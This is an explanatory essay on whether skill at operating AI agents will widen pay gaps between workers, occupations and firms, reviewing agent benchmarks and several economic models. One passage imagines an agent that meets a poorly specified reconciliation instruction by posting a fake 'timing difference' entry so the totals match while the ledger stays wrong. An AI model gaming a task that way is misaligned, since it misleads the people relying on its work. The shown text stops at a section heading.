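# Will Skill at Directing AI Agents Widen Pay and Firm Inequality?

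## What it means to operate AI agents, and which gaps could widen

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, using software tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a company's database. A person sets the task, answers questions along the way and accepts or rejects the result. Programmers took up agents early. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which extends the abilities of its coding agent to ordinary apps and files. Directing agents is becoming part of many jobs, and people seem to differ in how well they do it. Economists disagree about whether that difference will widen gaps in pay and gaps between firms.

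A chat assistant answers one message at a time, while an agent chooses a course of action and follows it. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an economist who is writing a paper. A search engine gives the economist a list of articles to read and reason about. A chat system will write a report, but only from articles the economist uploads. Deep Research, an agent that Google introduced and other companies copied, takes an instruction in plain language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and writes the report. The economist's effort shifts to saying what the report should cover and judging whether it is any good.

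### How much agents can finish, and how many one person can run

The usual measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon", introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs alone for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 it had reached about a working week and was doubling every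 3.6 months.

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The people whose completion times METR uses know little of the background, like new hires in their first week. Agents do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

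Records from inside AI companies put the length of tasks agents can reliably complete much lower than benchmarks do. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared an estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores, 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, with OpenAI's internal figure and found it 133 times too long, which puts the internal figure at about twelve minutes. Part of the difference arises because benchmark tasks come with instructions and a pass mark, while requests at work often have neither, and supplying them is a good part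 of operating agents.

Because an agent can work for a while between questions, one person can run several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, that means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, summed over agents that run in parallel. The figure measures machine time, not research output. Outside research labs, Gölles's *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (2026) describes a one-person arrangement in presales, the work that comes before a customer signs. Nine agents prepare meetings, draft quotes and monitor existing accounts, and Gölles approves everything before it reaches a customer.

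### The four parts of agent-operating skill

Agent-operating skill is the ability to specify work for agents, divide it among them, check the results and recover when they go wrong. For example, suppose an accountant has agents reconcile a company's cash account at the end of March. The company's ledger shows $500,000 in the bank, while the bank's statement shows $506,200. At first, the accountant sees only the $6,200 difference, which has four causes. A supplier has not yet cashed an $8,000 cheque, a customer's $3,000 payment has not reached the bank, the bank took a $200 fee that nobody entered in the ledger, and a clerk entered a $1,400 payment to a supplier twice. The true balance is $501,200.

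Telling the agents to make the two figures agree would be a poor instruction. An agent could comply by posting a single $6,200 entry labeled "timing difference", which would make the totals match but leave the ledger wrong. A better specification names the accounts and the cut-off date, requires a document to support every explanation, and lets the agents propose corrections but not post them. Shahidi and colleagues give a reason to think that writing such specifications will still be necessary after many improvements in AI. An agent can fail its principal (the person it acts for) because it misreads an instruction, or because the principal never put the wish into words. Better models fix the first problem, but the second may remain. Models can infer some of what people leave unsaid, though. In an experiment that Shahidi and colleagues describe, people wrote down which online tasks they liked,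 and an AI model could use the description to rank new tasks, reasonably guessing that someone who dislikes recording audio would also dislike recording video.

The next task is dividing the work among agents. The accountant might put one agent on supplier payments, one on customer receipts, one on bank charges and one on duplicate entries. Careless divisions produce errors that no agent working alone would make. If the supplier agent and the duplicates agent each delete one of the two $1,400 entries, the payment disappears from the ledger. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, recalls trying to remember which agent was working on which part of the code, because the agents could not see one another. Groth's remedy was an orchestrator, an agent that builds nothing itself but starts and coordinates other agents. Within two weeks, the agents had made more recorded changes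 to one of Groth's apps than Groth had in five years. However, the number of changes is a weak measure of value, and Groth reports still having become the bottleneck.

Much of the remaining human time goes to checking. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it sets for employees. The accountant therefore cannot take the agents' explanations on trust. Redoing every match by hand would take as long as doing the job without agents, so the skill lies in choosing checks that would expose a mistake. The $8,000 cheque is a good item to check, because April's bank statement will show whether the supplier cashed it.

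Suppose one of these checks shows that the agents used 30 March as the cut-off and left out the last day's payments. The accountant now has to trace which conclusions depended on the wrong date, undo those and keep the rest, and decide whether to correct the instruction and run the job again or finish by hand. Even expert users routinely have to recover from errors like this. OpenAI reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully between January and July 2026 involved at least one human intervention, but it did not measure how much skill those interventions took.

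Researchers would have to measure whether people who are good at one of the four parts are also good at the others, and whether operating agents well is a different skill from being good at one's job.

### Skill, expertise, access and ownership

Domain expertise is knowledge of the field the work belongs to. An experienced accountant knows that a cheque still uncashed after six months may point to a false supplier, and will look into it. A newcomer who is skilled with agents but doesn't know accounting would accept a tidy explanation and move on. The effect on pay depends on which kind of knowledge is harder to acquire. Established experts gain if agents are easy to direct and fields remain hard to master, but a junior who directs agents well could overtake them if that is the harder skill.

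Access is a separate matter. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) define the term as disparities in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Availability covers whether a person can get and afford an agent. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how reliable it is and which outside systems it can reach. Quantity is how many agents the person can run. They argue that quantity makes agents unlike earlier technologies, since running many at once resembles directing a workforce more than using a better tool. But returns from adding agents can fall sharply when the agents are similar, because their outputs overlap.

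Sharp and colleagues also distinguish access to a model from access to a working agent, which needs surrounding software, connections to data and somebody who can set it up. They grant that equal access would not produce equal results, because the complementary skills and knowledge are unevenly spread. Access and skill are therefore hard to tell apart in usage figures. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in August 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, attributes this gap to confidence, with a few people comfortable running many agents and most hesitant. Price and availability can explain little of the gap, because these people share an employer. But OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including project managers,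 so some of the gap probably reflects different jobs. The spending figures also don't show how much of the computing produced good work and how much was wasted.

A firm owns what stays behind when a worker leaves. If the accountant takes another job, the agent-operating skill and the accounting knowledge go too, while the ledgers, customer relationships, software and computing budget remain. But some of the operating skill can be stored in files. Gölles keeps each agent as a folder that holds its role, rules, permissions and running notes, and Groth wrote the orchestrator's way of working into a file that every project adopted. An employee who did the same on a company's computers would be turning part of a personal skill into something the company could copy and keep.

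### Four gaps and how to measure them

"Inequality" can refer to at least four gaps here, and agents could move them in different directions.

- Pay between workers in the same job, such as two accountants of the same grade. A common measure is the 90–10 wage ratio: the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. Economists apply the same ratio to a whole economy.
- Pay between occupations, or between people with different training. The skill premium is the extra pay earned by workers who have a given skill or education.
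- Differences between firms, in output per worker, sales or profit, and in what they pay similar people.
- The division between labour and capital. The labour share is the part of income, or of a firm's value added, that goes to workers; the remainder goes to owners.

The same pay gap can shrink by one measure and grow by another. If two workers earn $20 and $40 an hour, and some years later earn $30 and $54, the ratio of their pay has fallen from 2 to 1.8. By that measure, which economists mostly use, their pay has become more equal. But the difference has risen from $20 to $24 an hour. A claim that agents "narrow the gap" therefore means little unless its author specifies the measure.

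Pay gaps can also shrink within firms while growing between them. For example, two firms might each pay junior staff $20 and senior staff $40. If one benefits from agents and comes to pay $40 and $60, while the other pays $20 and $30, the ratio of senior to junior pay falls from 2 to 1.5 within each firm. But across both firms, the best-paid worker now earns three times as much as the worst-paid, up from twice as much. A study that looked only within firms would report falling inequality.

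The labour share can fall while every worker gets a raise. If a firm's value added grows from $100 million to $150 million and its wage bill grows from $60 million to $75 million, total pay rises by a quarter but the labour share falls from 60% to 50%.

All four gaps are in money, but most experiments with AI measure output, and a change in the output gap does not necessarily change the gap in money. Suppose an agent lifts a weaker accountant from four reconciliations a day to six, while a stronger colleague stays at eight. The ratio of their output falls from 2 to 1.33, but if the employer pays by grade, neither salary changes.

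### Why a useful skill may earn nothing extra

AI complements a skill if better AI raises what the skill earns, and substitutes for it if better AI lowers those earnings. The definitions are based on earnings because a worker can become much more productive and still earn less. For example, an accountant who closes the books of ten small clients a month at $300 each takes in $3,000, and AI agents might let the same accountant serve thirty. If few other accountants can do the same and enough clients want the service, the fee stays close to $300 and the accountant makes nearly $9,000, minus the cost of the agents. If every accountant can do it and clients don't need much more bookkeeping, competition drives the fee down. At $90, the accountant takes in $2,700 for three times the work. The technology and the rise in output are the same in both cases, but AI complements the accountant's skill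 only in the first.

The extra pay for directing agents well depends on scarcity in the same way. Office jobs require reading, but it earns no extra pay there because every applicant can read. Skill at operating agents could also stop earning extra pay if enough people learn it, or if agents come to need less of it. Sharp and colleagues expect that setting complex goals and managing delegation may demand high digital literacy in the short run, and that specialised technical skill may matter less as people come to delegate in everyday language. Groth's orchestrator has already taken over much of the task of dividing up the work. Yet Groth remained the bottleneck, so automating one part of the skill may raise the value of another, at least until agents can do that as well.

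Economists who study the question fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that agents multiply the value of scarce expertise because the most capable people can now direct far more work. Economists in this camp often model a firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which less expert people do routine work and pass hard cases up. The second holds that agents spread expertise, so ordinary workers can do what only specialists could and pay gaps narrow. The third expects most of the gain to go to leading firms and the owners of the AI systems, whatever happens to the gaps between workers.

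## The view that agents multiply the value of scarce expertise

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how new technology can let some people earn many times as much as others who are almost as good at the same job, which is known as the superstar effect. Each additional customer normally takes a producer more effort to serve than the last, which leaves room in the market for people who are not the best. When a technology reduces that extra effort, the best take on more customers and the others lose them.

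Koenig (2023) tested this idea in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* by comparing American labour markets that got a television station in the 1940s and 1950s with markets that did not. Early stations had to film live and nearby, so each one gave local entertainers a far larger audience than any auditorium could hold. According to the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), the share of entertainers among the top 1% of American earners doubled. The number of entertainment jobs fell by about 13%, and mid-paid jobs were hit hardest. These changes did not occur where the rollout stalled, and the effect on local pay faded once videotape moved filming to the national level.

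Koenig expects superstar effects only where two mediocre people cannot replace one very good one. In the lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) calls this condition indivisibility, meaning that an employer cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker". Accounting includes both kinds of work. Two slow clerks can enter as many receipts as one fast clerk, but if two accountants would each overlook a false supplier, hiring both does not uncover it.

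An accountant's judgment is also harder to broadcast than a comedian's act, because every set of books raises its own questions. But an accountant can apply that judgment to more books by supervising other people's work. In *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982), Rosen argued that when some people control the work of others, pay and firm size become more skewed than ability. Economists who expect agents to favour the most expert people build mainly on this second argument, replacing subordinates with agents.

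### How a hierarchy stretches an expert's time

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms put experts above less expert staff. It is difficult to match each problem to somebody who can solve it, because people often learn how hard a problem is only by trying it. So it makes sense for less expert workers to try every problem first and pass up the ones they can't solve. The workers learn to solve the common and easy problems, and the experts specialise in the rare and difficult ones.

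Suppose a firm employs bookkeepers who each take on one problem a day and solve 80% of them. A senior accountant needs a quarter of a day to handle each problem they can't solve. Each bookkeeper passes up 0.2 problems a day on average, which takes 0.05 of the accountant's day, so one accountant can support 20 bookkeepers. In general, if workers solve a share z of problems and the expert spends a fraction h of a day on each unsolved one, the expert's span of control is 1/(h(1 − z)) workers.

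The senior post could go to a good accountant, who can solve 90% of all problems, or an outstanding one, who can solve 99%. If each worked alone on one problem a day, their average daily output would differ by only 0.09 problems. At the head of the team, either one would receive the four problems a day that the bookkeepers could not solve, which come from the hardest fifth. The good accountant would solve two of them, bringing the team's total to 18 problems a day, while the outstanding one would solve 3.8, bringing it to 19.8. Leading the team therefore widens the gap between them from 0.09 to 1.8 problems a day, a factor of twenty, without any change in what either accountant knows.

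The accountants do not keep all of this, because the bookkeepers must be worth hiring at the wage rival firms offer. But a firm will pay up to 20 times as much for an extra point of knowledge if the person leads 20 people instead of working alone. Better experts also tend to lead better workers, who need less help, so the best experts have the largest teams. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that hierarchies widen differences in both knowledge and wages, compared with an economy in which everybody works alone. Low-skilled workers learn less, because somebody else handles the hard cases, and they also earn relatively less.

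### What an expert earns from directing agents

Experts who want 20 good bookkeepers have to find them and outbid other firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), Ide and Talamàs worked out what happens when experts can rent agents instead.

In the model, people differ only in the share of problems they can solve, and all have the same amount of time. Firms have at most two layers and compete until none makes a profit. All firms can rent the same AI, which turns computing power into agents that each solve the same fixed share of problems, always less than 100%. An agent can do routine work under a human expert, work alone, or advise a human worker. Computing power is plentiful enough relative to human time that there are more agents than people could direct, but there is still more work than people and agents can do together.

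The last two assumptions determine the price of an agent. Because people cannot direct all the agents, some agents work alone. If a solved problem is worth 1, an agent that solves 80% of problems produces 0.8 a day alone. At any lower rent, a firm could profit by renting another agent and letting it work alone, so competition drives the rent up to 0.8. Ide and Talamàs derive the general result that an agent's rent equals what it could produce alone.

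If agents replace the 20 bookkeepers, they cost 16 a day in total. The good accountant's team still completes 18 problems, which leaves an income of 2.0. The outstanding accountant's team completes 19.8, which leaves 3.8. A ten per cent difference in knowledge now makes one accountant's income almost twice the other's.

Now suppose that better agents solve 90% of problems. Each one needs help half as often, so the span of control doubles to 40. The 40 agents cost 36 a day and would complete 36 problems without help. The good accountant can solve nothing that the agents cannot, and now earns 0 from directing them. The outstanding accountant's agents complete 39.6 problems, which leaves 3.6 after paying for the agents, almost the same income as before.

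These incomes can be calculated more simply by multiplying the number of hard cases each accountant has time for by the share they can solve. Both have time for four a day, since each case takes a quarter of a day. When the stronger agents replace the weaker ones, the share the outstanding accountant can solve falls from 95% to 90%, and the other accountant's share falls from half to none. The number of agents doesn't enter the calculation, so the outstanding accountant runs twice as many of the stronger agents but earns 3.6 instead of 3.8. The number of agents people run is therefore a poor guide to what they can earn from them. In the model, income comes from solving what the agents get wrong, and doing it quickly.

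### Who gains from each kind of AI

Both accountants are experts, but Ide and Talamàs study other workers as well. They call AI "basic" if it solves about as many problems as routine workers did before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it solves about as many as experts did. They also consider advice-only AI, which can help a human worker with a hard problem but cannot do a job itself.

Their charts use an h of 0.5. The table below applies their equations to the accountants' h of 0.25 and assumes that knowledge varies evenly across people, from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them. Without AI, people who solve less than about 88% of problems would do routine work and the rest would be experts, so agents that solve 80% count as basic and agents that solve 90% count as advanced. Incomes are measured in solved problems per day.

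| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Agents that solve 80% | Agents that solve 90% | Advice-only AI that solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1.64 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 1.31 |

With basic agents, the gains go to the most knowledgeable people. The best experts stop helping human workers and direct agents instead, because agents are cheaper. A person who solves 80% of problems earned 0.91 before AI because firms competed for such workers, while an equally able agent costs 0.80. Some of the better routine workers move up into the experts' old roles. The remaining workers then get help from less knowledgeable people and complete fewer problems.

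That loss doesn't necessarily lower the income of the least knowledgeable, because their new supervisors are also paid less, which leaves the workers a larger share of what the team produces. Ide and Talamàs show that the larger share outweighs the poorer help only if the AI is good enough. In the accountants' case, the AI must solve about 85% of problems. At 80%, the least knowledgeable person's income falls from 0.64 to 0.60.

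Advanced agents change the outcome for the least knowledgeable workers. They can take over the expert's job of helping, so these workers get better help than before at a low price, and their income rises to 0.68. The best experts still gain, because they direct agents that do the routine work. People in the middle lose. Those who were only just good enough to be experts go back to routine work, and anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses. The good accountant, who solves 90% of problems, earned 2.00 by directing basic agents. With advanced agents, the accountant does best by working alone for 0.90, less than the 1.04 that the job paid before AI.

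Economists in the first camp expect the largest gains at the top, but their leading model does not imply that everybody else loses. In the model, autonomous AI of either kind raises total labour income. Labour's share of income still falls, because capital earns nothing before AI arrives and the owners of computing power collect rent afterwards.

Advice-only AI has almost the opposite effect. Because this kind of AI cannot work alone, spare computing power has no other use and its price falls to zero. A worker who relies on it solves 80% of problems with free help and keeps 0.80, regardless of how many he or she could have solved alone. The top experts lose some of the workers who needed them and have no agents to direct instead. Ide and Talamàs find that these experts can earn more or less with advice-only AI than with no AI, but always earn less than with autonomous agents. In the table,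 the outstanding accountant's earnings fall from 1.64 to 1.31.

The ratio of the highest income in the table to the lowest is about 2.6 without AI, 6.3 with basic agents, 5.3 with advanced agents, and 1.6 with advice-only AI. In November 2025 slides, Ide and Talamàs likewise said that in the model, autonomous AI raises inequality in labour income, advice-only AI lowers it, and total output is larger with autonomy. A government that restricted autonomy to protect the lowest-paid would give up some output.

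Evidence that firms reorganise in this way is thin so far. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which mergers and acquisitions lawyers said AI document review had freed juniors for client work and legal analysis, much as basic AI moves workers up in the model. They also cite research on investment banks, where AI took over tasks that juniors used to do with senior partners and left the juniors more distant from the partners, much as remaining workers receive poorer help in the model. Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal. Neither example includes a measure of pay, and the survey predates agents that can finish long tasks.

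### Which assumptions the result depends on

The rent for an agent depends on how much computing power there is. If there were too few agents for everyone who could profitably direct them, accountants would bid the rent above what an agent produces alone. If the rent rose from 0.80 to 0.85, each team of 20 would cost one more unit a day. The good accountant's income would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, and the outstanding accountant's from 3.8 to 2.8. The owners of the computing power would receive the difference, which is closer to what the third camp expects.

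Computing power could also become so plentiful that agents run out of work. In an extension of the model, everybody who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it cannot solve. According to Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, autonomy matters most at this point. Garicano argues that as long as computing has a price, very capable agents work alongside people, because human time is the scarce input and agents have other work to do. When the price reaches zero, autonomous agents that surpass nearly everybody would do most tasks without people. AI of the same quality that could only give advice would instead let everybody produce about the same, which would compress wages.

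Ide and Talamàs also assume that the value of a solved problem stays the same however many problems people and agents solve. If the extra work cut that value by half, everyone's income would halve, and both accountants could end up worse off than before agents. The outstanding one would still earn 1.9 times as much as the good one.

Another simplification is that every firm rents the same AI. Ide and Talamàs defend this by arguing that computing power is general-purpose, so customers can move it to whichever model is best. If several models needed similar amounts of computing, firms would use only the most capable. They would use weaker models only if those needed much less computing, as small models do today. Because all firms have access to the same agents and none earn profits, their economic model can explain gaps between people but not why some firms might pull ahead of others.

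The results above also require experts to give help fairly quickly. With an even spread of knowledge, an expert must spend less than three-quarters as long on a hard case as a worker spends on a problem. If help is slower, each expert can lead only a small team, and an earlier version of the paper shows that AI can then sometimes harm even the most knowledgeable. This is because slow help limits what experts can earn from directing agents. If each hard case takes 0.8 of a day, an expert can handle at most 1.25 a day, so nobody could earn more than 1.25 from directing agents.

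The model leaves out skill at operating agents, as distinct from domain expertise, because every expert in it takes the same time to deal with a failed problem. The formula can accommodate this skill, though. Suppose the good accountant is very skilled with agents and needs only an eighth of a day to diagnose and fix a failure. With agents that solve 80% of problems, this accountant has time for eight hard cases a day, solves half of them and earns 4.0, slightly more than the outstanding accountant's 3.8. With agents that solve 90%, the same person's income from directing falls to 0, because working faster does not help with problems he or she cannot solve. On this reading, agent-operating skill multiplies the value of expertise that goes beyond the AI's, but adds nothing for a person who knows only as much as the agents do.

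The model also assumes, optimistically, that workers know when they are stuck. Bookkeepers pass the problems they cannot solve to an accountant, and so do the agents that replace them. Real agents often return a wrong answer as if it were right, so a person has to check even the work that turns out to be fine. Suppose checking takes a twentieth of a day for each agent's output. Each agent that solves 80% of problems then uses 0.10 of the accountant's day instead of 0.05, so each accountant can direct 10 agents instead of 20, and both accountants' incomes halve, to 1.0 and 1.9. Better agents would not fix this unless they also became easier to check. With agents that solve 90% of problems, the outstanding accountant could direct only 13 and would earn 1.2. The case for large rewards at the top therefore depends on how quickly people can tell good work from bad.

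Even the outstanding accountant's advantage lasts only while there are problems the agents can't solve. As agents improve, it shrinks slowly at first and then fast. The accountant would earn 2.0 if agents solved 98% of problems and nothing if they solved 99%. Ide and Talamàs restrict their main results to AI that falls short of the most knowledgeable human. When they let AI solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose.

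They also concede that most AI systems fall somewhere between the extremes of full autonomy and advice only. Legal software, for example, can review documents and analyse contracts but cannot argue a case in court. They expect the effect on the whole economy to lie between their two sets of predictions, depending on how many tasks agents can carry out unaided. The same agents could also have different effects in different places. Being an expert takes more knowledge where people know more or communicate more easily, so an AI that counts as basic in a rich country may count as advanced in a poorer one. In the poorer country, it would raise the pay of the least knowledgeable and push some local experts back into routine work.

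## The view that agents spread expertise and narrow pay gaps

Economists who expect AI to narrow pay gaps start from the idea that expertise earns more because it is scarce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare American school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 for what is in effect the same job in the sky. Safety depends on both, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training, so controllers are scarcer and earn more. If AI let people with much less training do a controller's job, controllers' extra pay would shrink, and those who moved up into the job would earn more than before.

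### Which tasks a machine takes away

Machines have not always had this effect. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied how automation changed pay and employment across American occupations. They ask whether the tasks left after automation need more or less expertise, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked how many of an occupation's tasks machines could take over.

For example, a job might consist of four tasks that take 1, 2, 3 and 10 months to learn, an average of 4 months. If a machine takes over the 1-month task, the average rises to 5 months. Fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the 10-month task instead, the job still loses one of its four tasks, but the average falls to 2 months. More people then qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

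Autor and Thompson found that automation raised wages and cut employment in occupations where it removed inexpert tasks, and did the reverse where it removed expert ones. They predict opposite effects of computers on accounting clerks and inventory clerks, although a count of exposed tasks suggests similar effects. Computers took over much of the accounting clerks' routine recording and left them the harder work of tracing discrepancies. According to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell by a third between 1980 and 2018, while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. For inventory clerks, computers took over harder work, such as computing prices, and left them to count stock, so Autor and Thompson predict lower pay and higher employment.

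Automation can therefore widen pay gaps as well as narrow them. The second camp expects AI to narrow them because it can take on the hard tasks. Ordinary software follows written rules, so it suits routine work. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, AI learns from examples and can support decisions for which nobody can write the rules. If an AI agent could trace discrepancies as well as record transactions, it would take over the task that kept accounting clerks scarce. Their pay would then fall relative to other jobs, and people who could not have done the work before could take it up.

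### How simplification narrows pay

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses a model of the American labour market to estimate how large such an effect could be. It distinguishes three ways AI can change a task. Augmentation makes every worker faster at it. Automation does the task without the worker, who spends the time on other tasks. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires. Althoff and Reichardt compare simplification to the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, which also raises the relative pay of less skilled workers.

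Workers in the model have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher skills make a person somewhat more productive at every task. Falling d points short of a task's requirement in one skill also multiplies a worker's output by exp(−0.044d²), so being one point short reduces output by 4% and being two points short reduces it by 16%. Suppose AI lowers a task's verbal requirement from 5 to 4. A worker with a verbal skill of 3 was two points short and is now one point short, so their output rises by 14%. A worker with a verbal skill of 5 already met the requirement and gains nothing.

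No survey records how AI changes every task in the economy, so Althoff and Reichardt used language models to assess the 19,530 tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each task, the models estimated how much time AI would save, whether AI could do at least 90% of the task alone, and how much of each of 35 skills a worker would need with and without AI. The main results use ratings from Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024.

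The ratings depend on how capable AI becomes, so Althoff and Reichardt took three scenarios from a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues. The scenarios cover robots, science, writing and freelance software work, and their descriptions of software work are the easiest to compare.

| Scenario | Freelance software jobs that AI can do | Share of all tasks AI can do alone | Fall in the 90–10 wage ratio |
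|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | 14% | 13% |
| Moderate | Almost all of those that take five days | 22% | 24% |
| Rapid | All, and better than any freelancer | 37% | 33% |

Althoff and Reichardt considered the slow scenario closest to the AI of mid-2026. Agents have since moved towards the moderate scenario in software, but METR's one-week time horizon means they succeed at week-long jobs only about half the time. The moderate scenario requires them to succeed at almost all such jobs.

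In the model, the 90–10 wage ratio falls from 2.96 before AI to about 2.25 in the moderate scenario. Average wages rise by 28%. Most of the gain goes to the lowest-paid, while wages at the 99th percentile hardly change.

Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification. With only augmentation and automation, inequality would rise slightly, because both make nearly everyone in an occupation more productive by a similar proportion. Simplification raises the output of weaker workers relative to stronger ones in the same job, and it lets people enter better-paid jobs they didn't previously qualify for. In the moderate scenario, architecture, engineering and science see the largest increases in their share of employment and the largest falls in average pay, the same pattern Autor and Thompson found where automation removed expert tasks. Building cleaners see the largest rise in pay, as workers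 leave for other jobs.

But simplification does not explain why average wages rise. Augmentation alone would raise them by 22% and automation alone by 8%, while simplification alone would lower them by 3%. Workers in the model learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, so they learn less from easier ones. Average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34.

### What the 24 per cent rests on

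The size of the effect depends first on the language models' ratings. Althoff and Reichardt asked two economists to rate 200 combinations of skills and tasks from their own occupation, and the economists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the models' average ratings. That supports the ratings of economists' tasks but is little evidence about the ratings for plumbers or nurses. Job advertisements provide a broader check, though they don't measure pay. Before 2022, the expertise that employers asked for followed similar trends in occupations with high and low predicted simplification. Afterwards it fell further where predicted simplification was higher, and by early 2026 the difference had reached 0.4 standard deviations.

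The result also depends on how easily buyers switch between the products of different occupations, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. At that value, buyers switch little, so an occupation that becomes more productive has to cut its prices to sell the extra output, and its workers' pay rises little relative to others'. If an occupation's productivity rises by 20% and its workforce stays the same size, its relative pay rises by about 7%, compared with about 16% if the elasticity were 5. A low elasticity therefore limits how far AI can widen pay gaps by making well-paid occupations more productive.

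The headline figures come from a version of the model in which everyone uses AI. In a second version, firms pay an adoption cost for each worker, which Althoff and Reichardt estimated from surveys of AI use in 2024. This cost ranges from 28% of output for the slowest learners to 22% for the fastest. The 90–10 ratio then falls by 15% instead of 24%, and average wages rise by only 0.3%. Because the average barely changes, gains for some workers must come with losses for others. Althoff and Reichardt regard this version as conservative because adoption costs may fall as the technology matures.

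The model has no unemployment, even though some occupations lose more than half of their workers. It also understates the highest pay, giving the top 1% of earners 2% of all wages, compared with 5% in the survey data Althoff and Reichardt used to estimate it. Superstar effects, which the first camp expects to drive inequality, would show up mainly in the top pay that the model misses.

### Lower barriers against higher productivity

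Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, start from the same idea of expertise but reach a different result. In their main model, each person has a single level of expertise and can enter any occupation that requires that level or less. They measure an occupation's requirement as the average training time for its tasks, using ratings by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations.

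In this model, AI lowers entry requirements, which lets in more competitors and reduces the pay premium for scarce expertise. It also raises output per worker, which increases pay where the gains are largest. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI qualifies an additional 11% of the whole workforce for the average occupation and saves 17% of working time in it.

The variance of log wages measures inequality between occupations and rises when the ratios between wages grow. It is 0.201 before AI. Lower barriers alone reduce it to 0.187, and higher productivity alone raises it to 0.253. With both, it is 0.230, about 15% higher than before AI, because the productivity effect is larger.

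Productivity widens the gaps because estimated time savings are larger in more expert occupations. Lower barriers mainly reduce pay in the middle and upper middle of the wage distribution. Pay at the very top hardly falls, because few people fall just short of the expertise the most demanding jobs require. Postsecondary teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, for example, have similar shares of tasks that AI can automate, but the number of people qualified to be teaching assistants grows by close to 30% of the workforce, while the number qualified to be aerospace engineers barely changes. The most expert workers could therefore keep their pay premium while AI spreads expertise below them, which is partly what the first camp expects.

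Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only occupations, so they miss any narrowing of pay gaps among people in the same job, which Althoff and Reichardt include. The two papers also differ in the elasticity of substitution, which Hosseini and Lichtinger set at 5. Under their simplified condition, AI makes pay rise more steeply with expertise if the elasticity minus 1, multiplied by 0.036, exceeds 0.133. The 0.036 measures how quickly time savings grow with an occupation's expertise, and the 0.133 how quickly the pool of qualified people expands with it.

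With an elasticity of 5, the left-hand side is about 0.143, so the productivity effect narrowly outweighs the effect of lower barriers. Below an elasticity of about 4.7, the effect of lower barriers is larger. That would be the case with Autor and Thompson's value of 4, and by a wide margin with Althoff and Reichardt's 1.57. The condition describes only how steeply pay rises with expertise, and the productivity effect dominates by more in the full model, so the tipping point for overall inequality may be lower. Still, much of the disagreement between the two papers could come from the elasticity, which neither paper estimated.

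Narrowing would also take time. In an extended model with only lower barriers and workers who need time to retrain, the variance of log wages falls by about 9% in the long run. Half of that decline happens within five years and 80% within nine. The number of lawyers and judges more than doubles in the long run, and their pay falls by 17%.

### Does levelling only cheapen expertise?

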